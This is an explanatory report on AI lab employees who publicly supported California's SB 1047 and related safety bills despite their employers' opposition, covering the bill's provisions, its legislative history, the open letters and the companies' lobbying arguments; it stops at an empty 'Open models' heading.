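# AI company employees who publicly backed safety legislation their employers opposed

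## The bills and the people involved

Since 2024, employees of leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have several times publicly supported safety laws that their employers opposed. The best-known case is Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. In September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign it. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

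Not every signer was contradicting an employer. Musk endorsed the bill. Anthropic had pushed for changes to the final version. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that the company then told Newsom the state needed some framework for AI, without explicitly supporting or opposing this one. Axios nonetheless counted Anthropic among the bill's cautious supporters. An OpenAI researcher who signed was going against the company's formal position, while an Anthropic researcher who signed was going further than the company had.

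### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to very few models. Its final text defined a "covered model" as one whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further, would also come under the bill if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could reset the operation counts but not the dollar amounts, which would only be adjusted for inflation. The cost thresholds excluded small companies and most university groups.

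"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal if a person did them; or other harms of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

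Before training a covered model, a developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place, be able to shut the model down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the state attorney general the full version on request. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

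Three further duties gave outsiders some ways to check on developers. From 2026, each developer had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The company had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (its trained numerical parameters) or a model acting without a user's request.

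The attorney general was responsible for enforcement and could sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the maximum was about $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones.

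The bill also protected whistleblowers. A developer could not stop an employee from reporting to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, or retaliate afterwards, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the bill's safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. Contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks counted as employees. The protection covered only disclosures to those two officials, so it did not apply to signing a public letter in favour of a bill.

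### From introduction to veto

California's legislature has two houses, a Senate of 40 members and an Assembly of 80. A bill goes through committees and a vote of the full house in one, repeats the process in the other, and then goes to the governor. Outsiders can influence a bill at nearly every stage, but the kind of influence they can have changes as it advances.

In California, an outside organisation can act as a bill's "sponsor", which usually means that it helped to develop the proposal and campaigns for it. Economic Security California Action described itself as a co-sponsor of SB 1047 in *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024). Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Under the rules, committees then had to wait about a month before they could act on it.

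FastDemocracy's tracking page for the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act shows that the Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill 9–0 on 2 April and the Governmental Organization Committee passed it 11–0 on 23 April. The Appropriations Committee, which hears bills that cost the state money, first placed it on the "suspense file", a holding list, then passed it 5–0 on 16 May. The full Senate approved it 32–1 on 21 May.

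Before each hearing, committee staff write an analysis of the bill. According to the California Energy Commission's guide to the process, the analysis explains current law, describes what the bill would change, and usually lists supporters and opponents. Legislators vote on so many bills that the analysis may be the main thing they read about each one. Staff draw on position letters that companies, advocacy groups and individuals file through an online portal. The news organisation CalMatters (2026) counted more than 2,000 bills a year, some with dozens of letters each.

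A published list of a bill's supporters and opponents may not show that a company's position was conditional. The California Senate Public Safety Committee says in *Welcome to the Senate Standing Committee on Public Safety* that it will list "oppose unless amended" as opposition and will not list "support if amended" at all. Another California Senate committee has posted the same rule. The Public Safety Committee did not hear SB 1047, and other committees may have done things differently in 2024, but under a rule like this a reader would have to find the letter itself to learn of a company's conditional support.

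Letters to the California Legislature about bills are public records, but the legislature does not put them online, so anyone who wants them must ask staff for them bill by bill. The legislature refused CalMatters' request to get the letters as they arrive in its portal. In February 2026, two Assembly members, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Greg Wallis, introduced bills to require publication. Jerry Hill, a former Democratic senator, told CalMatters that some committee staff slanted their analyses, and he wanted the letters published so that legislators would not have to rely on those analyses alone.

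The Assembly privacy committee took up SB 1047 at its hearing on 18 June 2024. Bauer-Kahan, who ran the hearing, allowed two witnesses on each side of a bill and two minutes for each witness, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Anyone else, including an AI company employee without a witness slot, could only give their name, affiliation and position at the microphone.

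The privacy committee passed the bill 8–0. Opposition grew in later votes, which were 9–1 in the Assembly's Judiciary Committee on 2 July, 11–3 in Appropriations on 15 August, and 48–16 on the Assembly floor on 28 August. By then Wiener and the committees had amended the bill ten times. Because the Assembly had changed the text, the Senate had to vote again, and it approved the changes 30–9 on 29 August.

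The recorded totals were 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the final Senate vote, but some sources give other counts. On the day of the Assembly vote, Senator Scott Wiener's office reported 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and the Los Angeles Times reported 41–9 in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Wiener's office reported the final Senate vote as 29–9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The counts probably differ because members can add or change votes after a roll call as long as the result stands.

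The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he had until the end of the month to sign it, let it become law without his signature, or veto it. He could not amend it, so the employees' appeal came when they could influence only his decision, not the text. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill, mainly because it sorted models by size and cost and took no account of how people would use them. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. The Senate's 30 votes would have been enough, but the Assembly's 48 were six short of the 54 needed. The official record ends with the veto still awaiting consideration in the Senate.

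### The bills that followed, and federal pre-emption

Wiener came back in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the April version would protect employees who reported catastrophic risks and would set up a group to plan a public computing cluster for research. Wiener linked the bill to the vetoed one when he presented it to an Assembly committee, according to a CalMatters transcript. By September, California Legislature staff described a broader bill that also required developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger was imminent.

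New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), written by Assemblymember Alex Bores, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois followed in 2026 with Senate Bill 315, the work of Representative Daniel Didech. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, called it the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. That is the sponsors' own description, but the yearly outside audit, one of the stricter requirements in SB 1047, is now law in another state.

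Federal law can pre-empt all of these laws. A valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also forbid states to pass or enforce any rules on a subject. SB 1047 included a clause saying it would not apply where federal law pre-empted it. Some developers, including OpenAI in 2024, have argued that Congress should block state AI rules because fifty different sets would be unworkable. Wiener answered that Congress had shown no sign of passing its own rules, so blocking the states would leave developers with no binding rules. The US Senate removed a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill in 2025, and the argument has continued since.

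### Kinds of insider

In this report, an insider is a current or former employee of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The case for listening to insiders rests mostly on what they know. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 53 argued that most government bodies cannot evaluate these systems without information from inside the companies, and the bill's co-sponsors added that researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know of a serious danger. This is a strong argument for protecting an engineer who reports a failed safety test. Because someone can know a great deal about a model without any particular insight into statutes, it is a weaker argument for deferring to that engineer on whether 10^26 operations is a sensible legal threshold.

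An endorsement's value as evidence for lawmakers also depends on the endorser's position. Current employees have the freshest knowledge and the most to lose, since their pay, promotion and working relationships all depend on the employer. Their support can therefore be credible, because someone who did not mean it would be unlikely to take that risk. An employee of a company that fought the bill presumably risked more by signing than one whose chief executive had endorsed it.

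Former employees can usually speak more freely than current ones, but some have signed agreements not to criticise the company, and some still hold its shares. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly because the field moves fast. The larger difficulty is a selection effect. Someone who resigned over safety is likely to favour safety legislation, so their support alone is little evidence of what the colleagues who stayed think.

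Support from founders and executives differs from support from employees. An executive who still runs a company generally speaks for it, so an executive's endorsement is closer to a corporate position than to dissent. LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill* listed among SB 1047's supporters both whistleblowers who had worked at OpenAI and Musk, who helped start it. By 2024 Musk owned a competitor, xAI. His support may well have been sincere (he called it a "tough call"), but he had a commercial interest in rules that would bind OpenAI, even if they would also bind xAI.

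Anonymous signatures are the hardest to evaluate. Withholding a name suggests that the signer expects some penalty for speaking, which is informative if true. But an anonymous signer takes less risk, so the signature is a weaker signal, and readers must trust whoever checked that the signer works where the letter claims. No one can question an anonymous signer at a hearing, either. The usual channels in Sacramento also do little to accommodate them. For example, the California Senate's *Letters of Support and Opposition* says that one committee will list an individual's letter in its analysis only if the writer gives a full name and home address.

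The evidence on whether insiders of any kind made a difference is scattered across quite different sorts of record, each with its own gaps.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Open letters and statements | Who publicly backed a bill, and when | What the colleagues who did not sign thought |
| Company submissions | The employer's formal position and the changes it wanted | What its lobbyists said in private |
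| Laws and contracts | Which acts the law protects and which a contract forbids | Whether a company would enforce its terms |
| Personnel cases | What happened to someone after speaking out | How common this is, and often whether speaking out was the cause |
| Donation records | Where employees and companies put their money | Why they gave it |
| Hearings | What lawmakers heard and asked in public | Whether it changed a vote |
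| Bill histories | When the text changed and how members voted | Who prompted the change, unless a lawmaker says so |
| Experiments | Whether an insider's dissent sways the people tested | Whether a legislator under lobbying pressure would react the same way |

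## The 2024 employee letters for SB 1047

Current and former employees of frontier developers published three documents in the four months before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In June 2024, a small group asked AI companies to let staff speak openly about risk. In August, two former OpenAI employees criticized the company's opposition to the bill, and in September more than a hundred people asked Newsom to sign it.

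### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen people signed Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues' *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. Of the five current employees, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name and the four at OpenAI signed anonymously. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who helped to organise the letter, said those four feared retaliation, according to a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

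The signers addressed AI companies and did not mention SB 1047, which had passed the California Senate two weeks earlier. They argued that companies know much about their systems' abilities and weaknesses that outsiders do not, and have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, they wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable, but confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the company itself. They added that ordinary whistleblower law does little to help because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

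The signers asked companies for four commitments. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and would not punish critics by withholding vested pay or shares. It would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert body. It would let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The signers accepted that employees should try an anonymous process first once an adequate one existed, but wanted them to stay free to go to the public until then.

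OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and said staff already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. A company hotline would meet only part of the request, since the signers wanted a process that also reached regulators and an outside body.

Some readers thought the signers had written about the wrong thing. *The Open Letter*, a commentary from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, says its writer expected an account of dangers such as misinformation and loss of control over autonomous systems, but found a complaint about legal agreements. Sherwood News predicted that people who already doubted that AI could be catastrophic would see one more warning without compelling evidence.

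Kokotajlo said on a New York Times podcast that the agreements kept the signers from giving evidence, but Gazetteer SF reported that he also told the hosts that nobody needed OpenAI's secrets to see the danger, because public information was enough. If he was right, having worked at OpenAI added little to his case that advanced AI is dangerous, but much more to his case that companies were silencing their staff, which he knew about first-hand.

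The group's origins also matter for judging the letters that followed. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement. After the news site Vox exposed those agreements in May, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, offered free legal help, and Kokotajlo referred like-minded people who contacted him to Lessig. Within about a week of the letter, Lessig was representing 15 former OpenAI employees. The New York Times noted that some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism, a movement that had become concerned with existential threats from AI. Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 percent. Someone who believes that has reason to support almost any plausible safety rule, so his support is weak evidence that a particular rule is well designed.

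Kokotajlo told the newspaper that companies could not be left to regulate themselves and that the public needed a democratically accountable body in charge. California State Assembly staff soon quoted the letter in their analysis of SB 1047.

### Two former employees answer OpenAI

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 became public on 21 August 2024. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, a former OpenAI interpretability researcher (someone who studies the inner workings of models), responded with a letter to Newsom, Senate President pro Tempore Mike McGuire and Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas before the Assembly's floor vote. Their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) is dated 22 August, while the copy on the website of the bill's sponsors, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), is dated 23 August.

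Both men had signed the June letter. They now wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI "safely, honestly, and responsibly", and that its lobbying disappointed but did not surprise them. They argued that the public should not rely on the company's word, citing its exit agreements, a major security breach, the firing of a colleague who had raised security concerns, and the departure of prominent safety researchers. They linked most of this to press reports. Legislators could already have read nearly all of it, although some had first reached the press through former employees. The two men mainly added their willingness to vouch for it. They conceded that none of these incidents had caused a catastrophe, but attributed this to the limits of existing systems, not to good safety procedures.

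The rest of the letter rebutted OpenAI's case against the bill and required no inside knowledge. OpenAI preferred federal action. Saunders and Kokotajlo answered that existing federal efforts did not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause catastrophic harm. Like Wiener, they saw no prospect of Congress passing meaningful rules, and they added that if it did, it could override California's law. That does not answer the complaint about differing state laws, because companies would have to comply with them until Congress acted.

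Saunders and Kokotajlo also wrote that OpenAI had already promised most of what SB 1047 required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international AI summit in Seoul. They said the bill's main effect would be to make companies show that they were keeping these promises and to hold them responsible if they were not. They took OpenAI's resistance as a reason to doubt the promises. A more charitable explanation is that a company can sincerely intend to test its models and still not want a court to decide whether its tests were good enough. Either way, the earlier promises undercut any claim that the required tests were impractical.

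Saunders and Kokotajlo described the fear that developers would leave California as contrived. They wrote that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and had not left. They also pointed out that the bill would cover anyone doing business in California, wherever the company was based. A developer that moved its head office would therefore still have been covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

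Saunders and Kokotajlo, who had been accused of alarmism, were accepting much less than they had asked for in June. Right to Warn had called for employees to be free to take risk-related information to the public when no adequate channel existed. The two men now praised SB 1047's narrower protection, which covered only reports to state officials, as part of a careful balance that respected companies' intellectual property. They disagreed with some of the amendments Anthropic had requested but backed the amended bill, and they presented Anthropic's conduct as the constructive alternative to OpenAI's.

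An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with the letter's "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill*.

### The statement of 9 September

On Monday 9 September, the day the bill reached Newsom, employees published a statement that was much shorter and milder than the August letter and accused no company of wrongdoing. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, the signers wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They said it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier developers to test for such harms and put reasonable safeguards in place, and called the bill a meaningful step forward.

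Employees had the most to offer on the claim about feasibility. Legislators cannot easily tell whether a company is exaggerating when it calls a safety test unworkable, but the people who build and test models can. The signers did not defend the particular thresholds, penalties or audit rules in SB 1047, which would have been hard to do in a short text for more than a hundred people to sign.

Sources disagree about how many people signed. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113 signers and quoted a breakdown by the San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet. Axios reported "around 120". On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) claimed "120+" in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). A social media post urging Newsom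 to sign put the number above 125. Rounding and late signatures probably account for the differences. The sponsors also shortened the description of the signers to "employees at frontier AI companies", omitting that many had already left those companies.

Only the count of 113 comes with a breakdown. Thirty-seven of those signers were current employees of companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The other 76 were former staff, employees of companies that had not opposed the bill (Anthropic and xAI), and people who withheld their names. Tech.co does not give the number in each group. Some of the anonymous signers may also have been current employees of the three opposing companies, which would make 37 an undercount.

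The best-known signers were not among the 37. Hinton, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, had left Google. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable future systems, had resigned in May and joined Anthropic. Chris Olah was a co-founder of Anthropic, which by then thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, had endorsed the bill two weeks before. They brought the statement attention and expertise, but none of the four was defying a current employer. Few legislators would have heard of most of the signers who took that risk.

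### How large a share of staff signed

Thirty-seven people is a small part of the workforce at the three companies. The 2024 headcounts are rough, and the estimate for Meta's AI research division is the least reliable. The division is a better comparison than all of Meta because most Meta staff were not involved with frontier models.

| Company | Current employees who signed | Approximate headcount, 2024 | Share who signed |
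|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 19 | 2,600 (May) | 0.7% |
| OpenAI | 15 | At least 1,700 | 0.9% at most |
| Meta (AI research division) | 3 | 1,200 | 0.3% |
| Total | 37 | 5,500 | 0.7% |

The last column gives the share of staff who signed, which is a minimum for the share who supported SB 1047. Some supporters may have stayed silent because they feared for their jobs, disliked open letters or felt that legislation was not their business, and others may never have received the letter. The remaining 99 percent also included people who opposed the bill and people who had never thought about it, and nobody can tell from the list how large each group was.

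The signers' share also depends on which employees are counted. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) in August that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as capable as humans across most tasks, and that only about 16 remained. The 15 signers could be under 1 percent of OpenAI's employees but a large majority of those who studied the risks that SB 1047 addressed. There is no evidence, however, that they all belonged to the safety group. That group would be more relevant to a lawmaker who wanted expert opinion, but it would also be the most inclined to worry.

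The number of signers depends heavily on the circumstances of signing, as a later statement shows. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist were among them. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from the day of publication, includes 330 signers from OpenAI, 22 times as many as in 2024. OpenAI had grown, the technology had advanced and the request was different, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of having executives sign. Even so, signing alongside the chief scientist is much less risky for an employee than contradicting the company's lobbyists.

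### Who collected the signatures

Neither Axios nor Tech.co named an organiser for the September statement. The bill's sponsors listed the employees among their coalition in the press release about the veto, and offered journalists interviews with three former OpenAI staff, Saunders, Cullen O'Keefe and Jeffrey Wu. The contact for the interviews was at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation whose political arm was one of the sponsors. The sponsors had also posted the Saunders–Kokotajlo letter on their website. This suggests that the signers and the campaign knew each other well, but it does not prove that the sponsors drafted the September statement or gathered names for it.

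The list of signatories is not a reliable measure of what staff as a whole thought of SB 1047. Requests to sign a petition usually spread through friends, former colleagues and team chat groups. If this one started among people who worked on AI safety, it would have reached many likely supporters and few sceptics. An infrastructure engineer at Google DeepMind, for example, might never have been asked, whatever their view. Petitions also don't record opposition. Measuring overall staff opinion would have required an anonymous survey of a random sample of employees at each company.

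The campaign for the bill also had a link to an AI company. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an openly partisan account based on anonymous sources who supported the bill, described Dan Hendrycks, the founder of the Center for AI Safety, as a safety adviser to Musk's xAI. Opponents had accused him of a conflict of interest over a separate stake in an AI company. He gave up that stake, worth about $20 million by the same account, which removed his most obvious financial interest in the bill but not his connection with xAI.

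### Insiders who wanted a veto

An opposing open letter to Newsom, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, listed 228 signatories by 16 September. Four names appear twice, so at most 224 people had signed. Anyone could sign through a web form, and most signatories were start-up founders, investors, academics and staff of policy groups.

A few signers of the letter asking for a veto worked for companies that opposed the bill. The most prominent to name his company was Lukasz Kaiser of OpenAI, one of the inventors of the transformer (the design behind modern language models). Three people listed Meta as their employer, and one was a software engineer at Google. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed as a professor at New York University. These six compare with 37 who signed the statement for the bill. Only at Meta did the veto letter have more signers than the statement, with four to the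 statement's three.

The count of 37 employee signatures for the bill and six against is not a reliable measure of how many employees supported or opposed it. Employees who agreed with their company had little reason to sign, because its lobbyists were already making the case in Sacramento. Supporters of the bill had no such representation. The two letters also reached different people, since the one urging a veto circulated mainly among start-ups and investors and made no special appeal to staff of frontier developers.

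The opponents' main argument concerned open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. They wrote that they favoured regulation grounded in evidence but that SB 1047 would stifle open-source development, discourage investment and hurt small businesses. Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at the chip company Nvidia, commented beside his signature that large companies would find it too risky to release their weights, leaving the researchers who build on them with nothing to work with. The mechanism is plausible because a company that publishes its weights cannot recall them or control what others do with them, which would have made it harder to comply with the bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The bill did not cover small developers' own models, but many of those developers depended on large models that it would have covered. How much would have been lost depends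 on how often developers would actually have found an unreasonable risk, and the two sides disagreed about that.

Other signers thought the bill regulated the wrong thing. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor, wanted the state to regulate particular uses of AI, not the release of models. Newsom later gave a similar reason for his veto. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, expected companies to protect themselves in court by copying one another's safety practices, which would discourage them from trying something better.

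The most influential former insider against the bill was probably Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud. She came out against it in the same week that Bengio and Hinton endorsed it (The Markup, *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill*, 2024). In an opinion article, she argued that requiring developers to be able to shut down their models would devastate open-source AI. Astral Codex Ten relayed a rebuttal that called this false, and the bill's final text supports the rebuttal on that point, since the requirement covered only models and copies under the developer's control. Astral Codex Ten also complained that neither Li's article nor the politicians who cited it had mentioned her billion-dollar start-up, which had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned hard against the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former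 Speaker of the US House of Representatives, cited Li's views when she came out against SB 1047.

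## What the employers told lawmakers about SB 1047

For months the large AI companies left the public argument over SB 1047 to their trade associations. Korte and Gardiner (2024) reported in *Big Tech and the little guy* that Meta and Google had followed the bill closely while groups such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress spoke for the industry. In June 2024, when the bill was meeting little resistance in the legislature, the companies began writing to lawmakers under their own names.

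### The companies' letters

Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, told Assembly members and Newsom's administration in June that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks. In a five-page letter on 25 June, Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president and deputy chief privacy officer, said Meta shared Wiener's goal of safe development but thought the bill misunderstood the technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

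OpenAI (2024) did not send its letter until 21 August, a week before the Assembly's floor vote. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussion and supported the intent behind some provisions, especially the focus on safe development. But he headed the letter "OPPOSE" and did not request any amendments.

Anthropic (2024) instead sought amendments, telling Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, on 23 July that it did not support the bill as written but would if the legislature made all the changes it proposed. If lawmakers made only some of them, it might or might not support the bill. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a developer over inadequate safety measures before any harm occurred. Anthropic wanted developers to decide what went into their safety plans, and the state to step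 in before any harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. Under its proposal, a court would consider the quality of the plan after a catastrophe when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

Anthropic also asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, and for much narrower whistleblower protection. It wanted to protect only direct employees, and only when they reported false statements about a safety plan or a failure to follow it. It feared that broader wording would encourage spurious complaints that leaked trade secrets. Under its version, an engineer who thought a model was dangerous would have gained no new protection if the company was following its safety plan. The "Right to Warn" signers had complained about that gap in June.

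The Nation (2024) quoted a researcher at an unnamed leading company who said that safety colleagues broadly supported the bill and were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". This is one person's impression, but it suggests that some employees thought even a request for amendments was too hostile.

By 21 August, the day OpenAI declared its opposition, lawmakers had adopted many of Anthropic's changes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Newsom in a letter that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version his company wanted. He wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). Amodei still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, the ambiguous rules for auditors, and whistleblower protections that he called open to abuse. He favoured the bill's aims but did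 not endorse it, and he never asked Newsom to sign it.

Musk endorsed SB 1047 in a social media post on 26 August. Fortune (2024) reported that he cited the risk to the public and his more than 20 years of advocating AI regulation. He was far less specific than the other companies and did not say in the post which of the bill's duties he thought xAI could meet.

### Federal or state rules

Kwon's main argument was that Congress, not California, should regulate frontier models. He wrote that differing state laws would slow innovation and that a single federal framework would help the United States compete with China. He also objected to giving the state attorney general and a new Board of Frontier Models responsibility for protocols against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He argued that federal agencies had the expertise, and that states hiring from the same small pool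 of specialists would spread it more thinly. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) added that the requirements were premature and would duplicate federal work.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), from Scott Wiener's office, Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but said Californians would have no data privacy law if the state had waited for a federal one. He also named two supporters with national security experience, retired Air Force lieutenant general Jack Shanahan and former assistant secretary of defence Andrew Weber.

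Their endorsements did not answer Kwon's point about staffing, because they did not give a state agency people who could assess a bioweapons test. Amodei came closer to answering it. He accepted that the federal government might in theory be the right level to handle these risks, but doubted that Congress would act in time. He suggested that California could rely on guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, which would let the state use federal expertise without competing for it, but only as long as the federal government kept producing the guidance.

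Saunders and Kokotajlo went further than Wiener and accused the company of arguing in bad faith. When OpenAI protested that they had mischaracterised its position, its spokesperson referred reporters to Kwon's letter, according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'* (2024). Kwon had listed three federal bills that OpenAI supported:

- the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would give the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress;
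- the CREATE AI Act, which would widen access to computing and other resources for AI research;
- the National Science Foundation AI Education Act, which would train more people to work with AI.

The list supports OpenAI's claim that it favoured federal legislation. But by Kwon's own descriptions, none of the three bills would have required developers to test models or withhold dangerous ones. OpenAI asked California to leave regulation to the federal government while endorsing federal bills that mostly funded institutions, research and training. Saunders and Kokotajlo were therefore right that these bills could not replace SB 1047, although this does not prove that OpenAI was insincere about wanting stronger federal rules later.

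Kwon relied on voluntary commitments and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI to cover the period until Congress acted. The Markup reported that Wiener had already pointed out that the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal the order. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

### Companies and engineers leaving California

The Markup quotes Google as warning that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, while ThePrint attributes a similar warning to Meta. Kwon predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state, and quoted Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

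Wiener, like Saunders and Kokotajlo, replied that a company could not escape the bill by moving. He added that the industry had predicted an exodus over the 2018 privacy law and none had followed. These are good answers to the threat of relocation, but they don't address Lofgren's other worry, that companies would withhold products from Californians. The wider the bill's reach, the more a company would have to do so to escape it.

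Lofgren's letter, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, cited as an example a news report that Meta would not release a version of its Llama model in the European Union. Llama is an open model, so the example is stronger for companies that release open models than for companies like OpenAI, which sells access to its models and would have lost revenue by leaving the country's most populous state. A company that gives its weights away loses much less by excluding one market, though it would find it hard to keep freely copied files out of California.

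Kwon gave no evidence that engineers objected to the bill. Three weeks later, 15 OpenAI employees publicly asked Newsom to sign it, so at least some of the talent he was worried about losing did not share the company's view.

### Liability for other people's misuse

Sherman wrote that SB 1047 would make developers liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued in a submission quoted by California State Assembly staff that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open technology, wanted the law to divide responsibility between developers and those who deploy their models, according to what each could do to cause or prevent harm.

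Anthropic gave the most developed reply. In its July letter, the company conceded that courts would rightly not blame a laptop manufacturer if a terrorist used one of its machines to plan an attack, since the manufacturer could not realistically prevent it. Anthropic argued that an AI model is different because its developer can train it to refuse, so developers should investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps to prevent it. This answers Sherman well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, where the company can also monitor users and cut them off.

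This answer is weaker for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for modified copies unless someone else's fine-tuning passed the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Assembly staff, who otherwise defended the bill, doubted in June that a developer could guarantee safety for all fine-tuning below that threshold. They noted that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) began to change the behaviour of OpenAI's models, while leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

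The $10 million condition in the final bill left the original developer responsible for even more modified copies. Amendments had meanwhile reduced the developer's duty to reasonable care, so Meta would not have had to guarantee that nobody could misuse Llama. But the bill left open whether a developer could release weights and still meet that standard if it knew others could cheaply remove the safeguards. A court would have had to decide, and Meta had an understandable reason to avoid being the test case.

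### Open models

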